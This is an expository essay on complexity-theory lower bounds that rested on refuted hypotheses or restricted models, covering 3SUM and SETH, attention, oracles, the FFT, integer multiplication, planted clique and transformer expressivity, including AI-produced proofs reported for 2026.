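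Refuting a hypothesis does not refute the lower bounds derived from it. One example is the problem of deciding whether any three of n points in a plane lie on a straight line. 3SUM reduces to this problem, so a fast algorithm for the point problem would give one for 3SUM. But a fast algorithm for 3SUM does not give one for the point problem, and the best known algorithms for the point problem still take about n² steps. The point problem may be as hard as people thought, but they have lost their main reason for thinking so.

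New hypotheses may restore some of the lost lower bounds. Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that their method works only when the list of skills is much shorter than the lists of people and jobs. The hypothesis that the problem is hard in the balanced case, where the three lists are similar in length, has not been refuted, and many lower bounds could rest on it instead. Gasarch suggests assuming that 3SUM has no algorithm with an exponent below 1.5, "at least until AI gives" one. Such replacements rest on the same kind of evidence as the hypotheses that failed.

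Whether P equals NP is also still open. In *Open No More* (2026), about a large release of OpenAI proofs in early October, Fortnow wrote that none of them brought an answer any closer. The refutation of ETH later that month left the question open, because the new running time is still far above any polynomial. The speedup also doesn't extend to all NP problems. Reducing the travelling-salesman problem to 3-SAT creates so many extra variables that the new algorithm gives no improvement. The premise of an AI limit that assumes only that P and NP differ has therefore not been refuted.

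The practical effects are small so far. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the 3SUM exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1 per cent of the steps, before counting the algorithm's fixed overheads, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous". The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the lower exponent to halve the number of steps. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and brackets, a size no computer could store.

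### Must attention take quadratic time?

Some claims about the limits of AI relied on these hypotheses. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a mechanism called attention compares each token with the others. The standard method makes about n² comparisons for n tokens, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Engineers would like to know whether they can avoid this growth.

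Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if SETH is true, attention cannot be computed in less than quadratic time, even approximately. In 2023 Josh Alman, who later helped to refute the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, and Zhao Song showed that the time needed to approximate attention depends on the size of the numbers in its input. They gave a nearly linear-time method for small numbers. They also proved that if the numbers can exceed a certain threshold, no algorithm has a running time with an exponent below 2, again assuming SETH.

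The two papers use different reductions to derive a quadratic barrier for attention, but both lower bounds assume SETH. They lost that premise when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH. Alman and Song's fast method for small numbers still works because it never depended on SETH.

The refutation of SETH has not made attention faster to compute. The reductions turn formulas into attention problems, so a better way to solve formulas does not give a better way to compute attention. Quadratic time may still be necessary, and there may be another way to show it. Keles and colleagues' argument goes through the orthogonal vectors problem, so it could instead start from the assumption that this problem is hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams listed orthogonal vectors among the problems that their method does not affect, and the refutation of SETH does not give a fast algorithm for it. Belief that the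 problem is hard must now rest mostly on past failures to find a fast algorithm.

A third lower bound lost part of its support for a different reason. Jan van den Brand, Zhao Song and Tianyi Zhou designed a method that updates the results of attention when individual entries in its input change. It can make updates faster by making lookups slower, or the reverse. They proved that the method was essentially optimal at every setting of this trade-off, assuming a variant of one of the hinted conjectures. Alman and Vassilevska Williams showed that their algorithm refutes this variant at the end of the range where lookups are fastest, so the lower bound needs a new hypothesis there. The refutation does not cover the rest of the range.

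## What happened when many proofs used the same restricted model of computation?

The refuted hardness hypotheses were conjectures, and their failure made no theorem false. Correct theorems can also mislead if they all concern a restricted kind of computation and readers forget the restriction. Lipton (2013) gives a simple example from geometry in a blog post also called *No-Go Theorems*. Nineteenth-century mathematicians proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts, but putting a single mark on the ruler to record a distance makes this possible.

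It can be harder in computer science than in geometry to tell whether a restriction matters, especially when several proofs with different restrictions reach the same conclusion. In geometry, people are unlikely to mistake a theorem about unmarked rulers for one about all drawing instruments.

### Programs with an oracle

An oracle is an imaginary black box that answers any question of a certain kind in one step. A program can use the answers but can't see how the oracle produces them. Many proofs still work if every program has access to the same oracle, and complexity theorists say that these proofs relativise. For example, Turing's argument about the halting problem also shows that a program with an oracle cannot solve the halting problem for programs with that oracle.

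In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that no proof can settle whether P equals NP if its argument still holds when every machine is given the same oracle. They described one oracle relative to which P equals NP and another relative to which it does not.

The first oracle can answer any question that a program could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. With this oracle, programs can find solutions as easily as they can check them, so P and NP become equal.

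The second oracle acts like a set of closed boxes, 2ⁿ for each n, and the problem is to say whether any box for a given n contains a marble. Someone who knows where a marble is can prove it by opening one box, so the problem is in NP. A program without that knowledge has to search. For n = 30 there are about a billion boxes, and a program that takes n² steps can open at most 900. Baker, Gill and Solovay placed the marbles so that every polynomial-time program gets the answer wrong for some n, so P and NP are different with this oracle.

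A relativising proof would have to give the same answer with both oracles, so it cannot exist. Baker, Gill and Solovay concluded that the usual diagonal arguments, like the one Turing used, probably could not separate P from NP. Lipton writes that a successful proof cannot "simply treat Turing machines as black boxes" and must deal with the details of how they compute.

### Almost every oracle

Specially built oracles could make P and NP either equal or different, so Charles Bennett and Gill asked in 1981 what happens with a typical oracle. They proved that if a coin toss decides the oracle's yes-or-no answer to each possible question, P and NP differ with probability 1. For standard comparisons between classes of problems, the probability is always either 0 or 1, so almost all random oracles give the same result.

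Bennett and Gill proposed that what holds for almost every oracle also holds when programs have no oracle. This became known as the random oracle hypothesis. It seemed plausible because a random oracle's answers contain no hidden help with any particular problem. It also implied results that many complexity theorists expected, such as that P and NP differ.

The hypothesis is an extreme version of the argument from agreement, since it relies on infinitely many imaginary worlds that nearly all agree. But all those worlds contain a black box that the real world lacks.

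### How IP = PSPACE escaped the black box

The clearest counterexample came from interactive proofs, in which a verifier with polynomial time and random numbers questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover will almost certainly fail to convince it of a false one. IP is the class of problems with such proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory.

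You can easily convince someone that a logical formula has a solution by showing them one. Convincing them that it has none seems much harder, because every possible choice of true and false has to fail. In 1988 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle for which some claims of this type have no interactive proof. The following year Fortnow, Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found interactive proofs that ordinary formulas have no solution.

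Their method turns logic into arithmetic. Take the formula "x or y", which three of the four possible choices make true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, x + y − xy has the value 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Suppose the prover claims that there are three solutions:

1. The prover adds up the expression for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to 3.
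2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover's expression gives 6, which the prover must now justify. With x = 5 the original expression becomes 5 − 4y, and the prover sends this. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 5 and 1, which do add up to 6.
3. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7. The prover's new expression gives −23. The verifier puts 5 and 7 into the original expression and gets 5 + 7 − 35, which is also −23, and accepts.

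A prover who falsely claimed four solutions would have to send an incorrect expression in step 1, such as 2x + 1. This equals the correct expression only at x = 0, so after a random choice of x the prover would almost certainly have to defend another false value. The same method can check a claim that a formula has no solutions, and with 30 variables it takes about 30 rounds instead of a billion checks.

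The verifier can use the numbers 5 and 7, which are neither true nor false, because it has the formula and can rewrite it as arithmetic. An oracle only answers the questions it was built for, so the verifier has no formula in which to substitute a 5.

Within weeks, Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, proving that IP = PSPACE. Richard Chang and colleagues then proved, in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis Is False* (1994), that IP and PSPACE differ for almost every oracle. Together, the two results disprove the hypothesis. Stuart Kurtz had published a counterexample in 1983, but this one concerned classes that complexity theorists already cared about.

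Chang and colleagues also found that results under random oracles depend on small details of how a class is defined. They defined a class, IPP, in which the verifier only needs to be right more often than wrong, by any margin. IPP equals PSPACE with every oracle. IP equals PSPACE when there is no oracle, so IP and IPP are then the same class, but almost every random oracle separates them.

### What oracle results still teach

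The oracle theorems are still true, and researchers can still use them to see which methods to avoid. They are also directly relevant to real black boxes, since someone who can only open boxes does have to search them. By the same logic, a limit on auditors who can only send prompts to an AI system might not apply to auditors who can also examine its internal calculations.

In 2008, Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson investigated how far the new method could go by studying oracles that also accept numbers like 5 and 7 and reply with the value of a suitable polynomial. The proof that IP = PSPACE still works with such oracles. But Aaronson and Wigderson showed that techniques that work with all of them, which they called algebrising, cannot settle whether P equals NP either. Their definition gave researchers a specific restriction to check proposed proofs against. Physicists had no such definition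 in 1967, when three theorems about symmetry all assumed an ordinary Lie algebra.

These barriers limit proof methods, but they do not make P versus NP unanswerable. In November 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he now feels a proof of P ≠ NP itself "is not far".

### The fast Fourier transform

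Restrictions also shaped beliefs about the fast Fourier transform (FFT), one of the most widely used algorithms. The Fourier transform takes n measurements of a signal, such as a sound, and calculates how much of each frequency the signal contains. The FFT, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, does this in about n log n steps, where log n is the number of times n can be halved before reaching 1.

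A close relative, the Walsh–Hadamard transform, shows how the fast method saves steps. For four numbers a, b, c and d, it calculates a + b + c + d, a − b + c − d, a + b − c − d and a − b − c + d. Calculating each one separately takes 12 additions and subtractions. The fast method first finds a + b, a − b, c + d and c − d, then combines these in pairs, for a total of 8. For about a million numbers, the fast method takes 21 million steps instead of roughly a trillion.

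The standard way to measure how much arithmetic a Fourier transform takes is to count the gates in a linear circuit. Each gate takes two values already available, multiplies each by a constant and adds the results. Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that if no constant is larger than 1 in size, the Fourier transform needs at least ½ n log n gates. The FFT is therefore within a small factor of the best possible circuit of this kind.

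Ailon (2014), in *An Omega((n log n)/R) Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation*, explains Morgenstern's argument, which uses the determinant, a measure of how much a calculation stretches volumes. Morgenstern tracked the largest determinant of any square part of the table describing the calculation so far. This value starts at 1, and each gate can at most double it. For the complete transform it must reach n to the power n/2, which takes at least ½ n log n gates. For n = 4, it must reach 16, so at least 4 gates are necessary.

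But much simpler calculations have the same determinant as the Fourier transform. One example is multiplying each of 2²⁰ numbers, about a million, by 1,024. If the constants cannot exceed 1, the quickest way to enlarge a number is to add it to itself, so each number needs ten doublings, or about 10 million gates in total. Morgenstern's formula gives the same bound for the Fourier transform of 2²⁰ numbers. If a constant of 1,024 were allowed, the multiplication would need only one gate per number. The bound therefore depends on how much the numbers grow, not on how thoroughly the transform mixes them. *Tighter Fourier Transform Complexity Tradeoffs* (2014) calls this "not a satisfying conclusion".

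Morgenstern's method also gives no useful bound if we scale the transform to leave volumes unchanged, which makes its determinant 1. But Ailon sees no reason why rescaling should make the transform easier to compute.

### More restrictions, same answer

Other researchers reached n log n by different routes. Ailon (2016), in *Paraunitary Matrices, Entropy, Algebraic Condition Number and Fourier Computation*, reviews their results and points out what each leaves open:

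- Victor Pan's bound applies to circuits that work in synchronised layers. Ailon comments that it is unclear why the best circuit should have to.
- Christos Papadimitriou's applies to finite number systems and allows multiplication only by certain constants that the FFT uses. Ailon could not see how to extend it to the ordinary scaled transform.
- Ailon's own first bound, in *A Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation in a Linear Model* (2013), allows only steps that rotate two values, with no extra memory.

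Ailon's proof does measure mixing, using entropy, a measure of how evenly something is distributed. Each stored value depends on a single input at the start and equally on all n inputs at the end, so the total entropy must rise from 0 to n log n. A rotation can change it by at most 2, so the transform needs at least ½ n log n rotations.

In 2014 he relaxed the restriction to also allow multiplication by constants, but limited the condition number R, the ratio between the most and the least that the calculation so far can stretch an input. A high ratio makes rounding errors more likely to grow. His new lower bound is proportional to n log n divided by R, so a circuit of this kind can be ten times faster than the FFT only if R is at least ten times some constant.

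Each new proof dealt with a weakness in an earlier one, as the symmetry theorems did. But some version of the FFT satisfies each of these restrictions, since it has layers, needs no constant larger than 1, and can work by rotations alone. The FFT takes about n log n operations, so nobody could have proved a much higher bound for any class of circuits that includes it. Researchers kept studying circuits that resembled this algorithm, so their agreement on n log n was less remarkable than it looked.

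The experts knew about the restrictions. Ailon wrote in 2014 that nobody had a non-trivial lower bound without "very strong assumptions" about the model of computation. In the same paper, he called the FFT an algorithm "that is believed to be optimal".

### The answer without the restrictions

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm for the discrete Fourier transform that is faster than n log n. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gave its running time as roughly n(log n)^0.9999999999999. *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (2026) lowered the power to about 0.997, which would save about 1 per cent of the running time on a million samples, before counting fixed overheads.

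The full answer for linear circuits followed on 24 November. OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform needs at least about n√(log n) gates, and that n(log n)^c gates are enough for large n, for any fixed c above 1/2. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the circuits can use constants of any size and have any depth. Lean has checked both bounds.

The faster circuit starts from the Walsh–Hadamard transform and handles many inputs together. A fairly simple polynomial predicts almost all the results exactly, and the circuit corrects the few exceptions, whose positions are known in advance. To prove the lower bound, OpenAI showed how to split the calculation of any small circuit into one part with a simple structure and another with few non-zero entries. The Fourier transform cannot be split this way unless the circuit has about n√(log n) gates.

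Researchers had wanted a lower bound like this since the 1970s, when Leslie Valiant studied the problem. Until now, nobody had proved that any explicitly described linear calculation needs more than a fixed multiple of n gates in an unrestricted circuit. The number of gates does grow faster than n, but not as fast as the restricted theorems suggested.

These theorems are all still true, so they constrain the new circuits. Morgenstern's theorem implies that a large enough circuit of the new kind for the unscaled transform must contain a constant above 1. This is a weak constraint, because a circuit could do all its scaling at the end with just n gates. Ailon's theorem is more useful because it implies that a much faster circuit must either pass through a badly conditioned stage, where rounding errors can grow, or use extra memory in a way his model does not allow. He also conjectured that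 the condition number would have to grow exponentially with the speedup.

Maier notes that the linear-circuit model doesn't count the work of preparing awkward constants or moving data, which takes up much of the time in real programs. For a million samples, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so even a perfect implementation could be only four or five times faster before counting overheads. He expects medical scanners and audio software to keep using the FFT.

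### Multiplying whole numbers

The school method of multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes about n² steps for n-digit numbers. Mathematicians believed for millennia that no method was faster, until a 23-year-old proved otherwise in 1960 (Murtagh, 2026, *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*).

The student was Anatoly Karatsuba, who found how to replace four multiplications with three. To multiply 23 by 47, his method uses 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 7 = 21 and (2 + 3) × (4 + 7) = 55. Subtracting 8 and 21 from 55 leaves 26, the number of tens, which the school method needs two multiplications to find. The answer is 800 + 260 + 21 = 1,081. Repeating the trick on smaller and smaller pieces lowers the exponent from 2 to about 1.58.

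In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen used Fourier transforms to multiply two n-digit numbers in close to n log n steps, and conjectured that n log n was the best possible. In 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published an algorithm that reached n log n.

The best evidence that nobody could do better was another theorem about a restricted model. In 1974 Michael Paterson, Michael Fischer and Albert Meyer proved an n log n lower bound for online multiplication, in which a machine must write each digit of the answer before it reads the next digits of the two numbers. In the example above, the machine would have to write the final 1 after seeing only the 3 and the 7. Specialists knew that ordinary multiplication has no such rule and that they had no comparable bound for it. The belief that nobody could do better also overlapped with the belief about the FFT, because the fastest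 multiplication methods used Fourier transforms.

OpenAI's October release included an algorithm that multiplies n-bit numbers in fewer than n log n steps. Harvey (2026) writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that the n log n bound "was widely believed to be optimal". He adds that, unlike most of the other results in the release, this one was not expected to be true.

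The new algorithm builds on Harvey's own and lowers the power of log n from 1 to 1 − 2⁻¹⁸². The saving would reach a factor of two only when log n reached 2 to the power 2¹⁸², far beyond any number a computer could store. Harvey still considers it an enormous improvement in theory. For large enough n, any fixed positive power of log n exceeds the savings that he and others had made since 1971, which were all smaller than log log n.

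The theorem about online multiplication is unaffected, because the new algorithm doesn't follow the online rule. For ordinary multiplication, Harvey suggests defining an exponent as the lowest power of log n that any algorithm can approach, and the new algorithm shows that this exponent is below 1. OpenAI's November paper established that the corresponding exponent for multiplying polynomials is one half. That result doesn't settle the exponent for integers, because it counts each operation on two coefficients as one step, whereas integer multiplication is measured in operations on single bits.

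## Which agreeing limits in learning theory shared an assumption?

In two cases from learning theory, as with the Fourier transform, the agreeing proofs covered only restricted methods. In the first, four frameworks suggested that computers cannot quickly find certain patterns in data, but none covered algorithms that exploit exact algebraic relationships. In the second, several theorems about transformers assumed that a model must answer without writing down intermediate steps.

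### Four kinds of evidence for hardness

Suppose a social network has a million members, and a coin toss has decided whether each pair are friends. Somebody then picks k members at random and makes them all friends with one another, forming a clique. An exhaustive search can find it if k is more than about 40, because cliques that large almost never arise by chance. But the search would take far too long, and every known fast algorithm needs k to be at least around 1,000, the square root of a million. According to the planted clique conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm can do much better.

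Nobody knows how to derive this conjecture from P ≠ NP, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case and this network is random. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) explains that researchers instead gather evidence by proving that restricted classes of algorithms fail. Much of this evidence comes from four frameworks.

Statistical-query algorithms learn by querying averages, such as the share of patients over 60 who have a disease, rather than individual examples. The answers may be off by about as much as an estimate from a limited sample. Michael Kearns proposed this model in the 1990s to design algorithms that tolerate noise, since a few wrong records hardly change an average. A lower bound in this model shows that any such algorithm needs a very large number of queries to solve a given problem.

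A low-degree polynomial adds up products of a few data entries each. In the social network, let an entry be 1 if two people are friends and 0 if not. Multiplying the three entries for Ann, Bob and Carol gives 1 only if all three are friends with each other, so adding up these products for every trio counts the triangles. This degree-3 polynomial can detect a planted clique if the clique adds many more triangles than chance variation would. Researchers usually allow degrees up to about the logarithm of the size of the data.

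Sum-of-squares relaxations replace a hard search with a search for a simple algebraic proof. The proof expresses a polynomial as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so it is never zero. A computer can find such proofs efficiently if the polynomials in them have low degree. A lower bound for planted clique shows that low-degree proofs cannot rule out a large clique in a purely random network, even though the network does not contain one.

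A problem has the overlap gap property if, for example, any two good solutions share either more than 90 per cent of their entries or less than 50 per cent. An algorithm that improves a guess by small changes then cannot get from one cluster of good solutions to another without passing through bad ones. Researchers use such gaps to show that local search and similar methods fail.

For many problems, several of these frameworks give the same limit. Brennan, Bresler and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent* that this agreement "appears to be a miracle" and asked whether some of the frameworks were really the same.

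### Two frameworks that are nearly one

"Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent" proves that, under mild conditions, low-degree polynomials and statistical queries have almost the same power. If a small number of queries can detect a pattern, so can a polynomial of fairly low degree, given somewhat more data. Conversely, if a low-degree polynomial can detect a pattern, the usual way of proving that statistical queries fail gives only a weak bound.

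The theorem excludes problems that can be solved by a complicated calculation on a few samples. Planted clique in its usual form is one of these, because the whole network is a single sample. An algorithm could use one query to check whether the network contains a clique of size k, and the problem would count as easy under the framework, which measures difficulty by the number of queries and not the work of answering them. But Brennan and colleagues show that adding a little noise makes the theorem apply to almost any reasonable problem, unless a few samples were already enough to solve it.

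So if someone has shown that low-degree polynomials cannot solve a problem of this kind, we should expect a similar result for statistical queries, and proving it adds almost no evidence. Zadik and colleagues report that researchers also believe sum-of-squares methods are about as powerful as low-degree polynomials, though they have no formal proof.

The equivalence of different definitions of computability helped the case for the Church–Turing thesis because Turing had argued directly for one of them. Nobody has a comparable argument that low-degree polynomials can do whatever any fast algorithm can. The main evidence is a long list of problems where the best known algorithm succeeds exactly when low-degree polynomials do. However, many of those algorithms amount to evaluating low-degree polynomials, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

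### Learning parity

A much older problem shows what the frameworks leave out. A learner sees strings of n bits, each labeled 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain secret positions are 1s, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to find those positions.

Any two different rules of this kind agree on exactly half of all strings. A statistical-query learner that queries how often the labels match a particular rule gets 50 per cent for every wrong rule and 100 per cent for the right one, so a wrong guess rules out only that rule. There are 2ⁿ possible rules, or about a billion for n = 30. Cleverer queries help only a little, and the number needed still grows exponentially with n.

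A learner who can see the examples can treat each one as an equation. Take strings of three bits, and let s₁ be 1 if the first position is secret and 0 if it is not, and likewise for s₂ and s₃. We care only whether totals are odd (1) or even (0):

- The string 110 with label 1 gives s₁ + s₂ = 1.
- The string 011 with label 1 gives s₂ + s₃ = 1.
- The string 111 with label 0 gives s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

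Since s₁ + s₂ is odd and adding s₃ makes the total even, s₃ must be 1. Then s₂ is 0 and s₁ is 1, so the secret positions are the first and third. This method, Gaussian elimination, needs only slightly more than n random examples and about n³ steps. For n = 30, that is about 30 examples and 27,000 steps.

Zadik and colleagues note that parity is hard in three frameworks: statistical queries, low-degree polynomials and sum-of-squares methods. A student could still solve a small case by hand.

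Defenders of the frameworks reply that Gaussian elimination is brittle. Suppose there are 1,000 bits and each label has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that 1,000 examples all have correct labels is about 1 in 23,000, and a single wrong equation can ruin the solution, whereas errors at this rate would barely change an average. On this view, the frameworks describe the limits of methods that tolerate noise, which is what matters for real data.

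### A hidden direction

According to Zadik and colleagues, the only known exceptions of this kind had been parity and similar problems based on linear equations. Their own exception uses a different method. The task is to find a hidden direction in a cloud of points in d dimensions. Every point lies at exactly +1 or −1 along that direction, and the points follow an ordinary bell curve in all other directions.

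The best earlier fast algorithm needed roughly d² points, or 10,000 for d = 100. Low-degree polynomials fail with far fewer than d² points, and sum-of-squares methods fail below about d^1.5, or 1,000. The new algorithm needs d + 1 points, or 101, and no method, however slow, can reliably find the direction with d − 1 points.

It works because we can always multiply 101 points in 100 dimensions by numbers, not all zero, so that the results add up to zero. They must also add up to zero along the hidden direction, where each point is either +1 or −1. Suppose there were only three points, with multipliers 1, 0.37 and 0.63. The only signs that make the total zero are +, −, − and their opposites, so the second and third points must lie on the same side. Trying every combination of signs for 101 points would take far too long, but a method for finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of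 points) recovers the signs in polynomial time.

Lattice methods had already solved another problem, a form of regression, from a single sample, even though lower bounds based on the overlap gap property had shown that local search fails on it. So for each of the four frameworks, researchers knew of a problem that was hard by the framework's criterion but could be solved quickly with exact algebra.

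The lattice method is also brittle. For 100 dimensions, the published version keeps more than 100 million binary digits of each multiplier, and tiny errors in the +1s and −1s would defeat it. But the points themselves are full of noise in 99 of the 100 directions, so anyone using the defence based on noise needs to specify the kind of noise.

Zadik and colleagues add that planted clique may not qualify as noisy either. A clique of 1,000 people has 499,500 friendships. If coin tosses decided whether to keep each of 1 per cent of them, about 2,500 would disappear, and the group would no longer be a clique. They conclude that low-degree and sum-of-squares bounds give no principled reason to think planted clique is hard. Those bounds are better evidence that it is hard to find a group that is unusually dense but not a clique.

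### The noise defence becomes a conjecture

In 2018 Samuel Hopkins turned the defence into a precise conjecture about symmetric problems, in which relabelling the members of the network makes no difference. He conjectured that if low-degree polynomials cannot tell the patterned data from pure chance, no polynomial-time algorithm can do so after a fixed share of the data is replaced with random noise.

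Holmgren and Wein (2020), in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, refuted a version of the conjecture for real-valued data. The noise in that version replaced some entries but left the others exact, and a single exact number can encode a lot of information in its digits. They suggested adding a little noise to every entry instead. They also showed that the conjecture fails without the symmetry condition, but argued that neither result undermined the general approach.

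The version for networks had not yet been refuted. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, observe that people had taken the failure to disprove it as an argument in its favour, as computer scientists had with 3SUM. They then refute a widely used general form, which predicts longer running times when polynomials of higher degree fail. In their example, which is symmetric and noisy, polynomials fail up to a degree almost as high as n. The conjecture therefore predicts a nearly exponential running time, but their algorithm takes only about n^(log n) steps. That is still more than any polynomial, so the result does not refute Hopkins's original claim about polynomial time.

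The polynomial-time low-degree conjecture lasted about another year. In April 2026, *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) described a noisy problem that is predicted to be exponentially hard by the low-degree method but can be solved by a polynomial-time algorithm. That problem lacks the symmetry the conjecture requires, but in July *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) gave a counterexample that meets all of Hopkins's conditions.

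In Mao's planted network, each member has a hidden code, and a formula determines from any two members' codes whether they are friends. Any small set of pairs looks exactly like coin tosses, so low-degree polynomials can't distinguish this network from a random one. A test based on Gaussian elimination can. It uses a few members as anchors and a larger group of other members, about 1,000 in a network of a million. For each member of the larger group, the test records friendships with the anchors as a column of 0s and 1s, then extends the column with products of its entries. In a random network, the extended columns are almost certainly linearly independent. In the planted network, some are combinations of others because they come from the same formula, and Gaussian elimination detects this.

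The test still works with some noise because the original columns are short. With 80 anchors and 1 per cent of the entries replaced, for instance, about 45 per cent of the columns would have no replaced entries. The test works only at low noise levels, but under the conjecture the problem should have been hard at every fixed level, including low ones.

The shared assumption was that a little noise destroys any algebraic structure a fast algorithm could use. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude structure that remains detectable after noise, but nobody has found a natural condition that excludes it.

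The survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) offers a more modest defence. For one counterexample, it calls the threshold from low-degree polynomials "robust" and arguably more meaningful than the true threshold. This defence is reasonable for someone who wants a practical method for messy data, but it means giving up the claim that no fast algorithm exists. Most of the counterexamples are also artificial, and none provides a fast way to find planted cliques.

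A fast algorithm for a noisy version of the hidden-direction problem would also solve certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. That belief is unproved, but the argument covers every type of algorithm, including the algebraic ones that the four frameworks miss, so it adds more evidence of hardness than another restricted framework would.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

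Limits on transformers raise the same issue in a simpler form. A language model produces one token at a time, and for each token the text so far passes once through a fixed number of layers. A model with 100 layers takes the same number of successive steps per token for a ten-word question as for a million-word one, although it does more computation in parallel for the longer text.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a single pass can solve only problems in the class TC0. A problem is in TC0 if circuits can solve it with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates, where a gate may take a majority vote among any number of inputs. TC0 includes adding and multiplying whole numbers.

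TC0 probably does not include following a long shuffle. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and each instruction swaps the cups in two positions. A person can follow the ball by remembering one position at a time. But if TC0 is smaller than the class NC1, as most experts believe, no circuit with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of gates can give the ball's final position for lists of every length. The theorem that one pass stays within TC0 does not depend on this belief, but the conclusion about the cups does.

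Merrill and Sabharwal also limited the precision of the model's numbers. They let the number of digits grow with the logarithm of the text's length, so a text of a million tokens allows about 20 binary digits, enough to count the tokens. *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* (2024) reports a tighter bound for models with a constant number of digits, which fall within AC0. Circuits in this class have no majority votes and cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. A proof of this kind needs some limit on precision, because a number with unlimited digits could store a whole text.

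*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, essentially all known results about transformers that answer directly placed them inside TC0. Researchers had shown this using both circuits and logic. Merrill and Sabharwal, for example, found that a logic with the phrase "for most positions" can describe everything such a model computes. But that logic defines essentially the same class of problems as TC0, so the circuit and logic results are nearly the same theorem.

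### How written steps change the answer

All these results assume that the model gives its answer in one pass. Most current systems write out intermediate steps first, a practice known as chain of thought, and each token they write becomes part of the input to the next pass. In the shuffle, the model can write the ball's position after every swap, so each pass only has to combine the last position with the next swap.

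Several groups worked out how much this adds:

- Guhao Feng and colleagues studied arithmetic and systems of equations. They showed that a transformer of fixed depth can solve these problems by writing out steps, but cannot answer directly if TC0 is smaller than NC1. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) attributes the gain to the extra successive calculations.
- Merrill and Sabharwal kept their earlier assumption about precision in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the same ones that ordinary programs can solve in polynomial time.
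- Zhiyuan Li and colleagues considered models with a fixed number of digits. As *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) summarises their result, a model that writes T tokens can simulate a circuit with T gates, even if every gate has to wait for the one before it.

A transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of steps. The theorems about TC0 are still true of each pass, but little follows from them about a system that makes thousands of passes. The papers state openly that the theorems cover a single pass, and Merrill and Sabharwal proved results both for a single pass and for many. A reader would be misled only by assuming that a chatbot must answer in one pass.

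Models can also get around the limit without written steps. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* solves its test problem by letting the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the problem's size. Other designs run the same layers repeatedly before producing a token.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (November 2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of steps lets transformers solve more problems. So a model with a capped number of steps still has real limits, but they depend on the cap.

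Learning a method is also harder than representing it. Many of the positive results describe transformers with hand-chosen weights. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) discusses a theorem by Kraus and colleagues about transformers that learn from short examples and must then handle longer ones. Given a finite set of tokens and a standard way of marking their positions, the problems these transformers can learn this way stay within TC0, even when they write out intermediate steps.

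TC0 appears again, but as a limit on what the network can learn rather than on what it can represent. This result deserves more weight than another proof about a single pass would, because it still holds when the model can write out its steps. But it concerns success at unlimited lengths, so a trained model could still follow every shuffle a user is likely to give it.

### The argument of Sikka and Sikka

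Sikka and Sikka (2025) claim a much broader limit in a short paper, *Hallucination Stations*. They start from the amount of arithmetic a language model does, which they put at about N² × d operations for a prompt of N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers representing each token. The N² term is there because the number of operations in attention usually grows with the square of the prompt's length. One small model they tested performed about 109 billion operations on any 17-token prompt.

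Sikka and Sikka then use the time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It implies that some problems are solvable in about n³ steps but not in about n². Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt contains a task of size n that takes n³ steps or more, a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate". They also conclude that such an agent cannot, in general, check another agent's work on the task.

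The main problem is that N² × d is the computation needed for one token, not for a whole answer. One of their examples is the task of listing every string of a given length. With only the letters a and b, there are 1,048,576 strings of length 20, so a model that lists them all has to make at least about a million passes, and its total computation grows with the length of the list.

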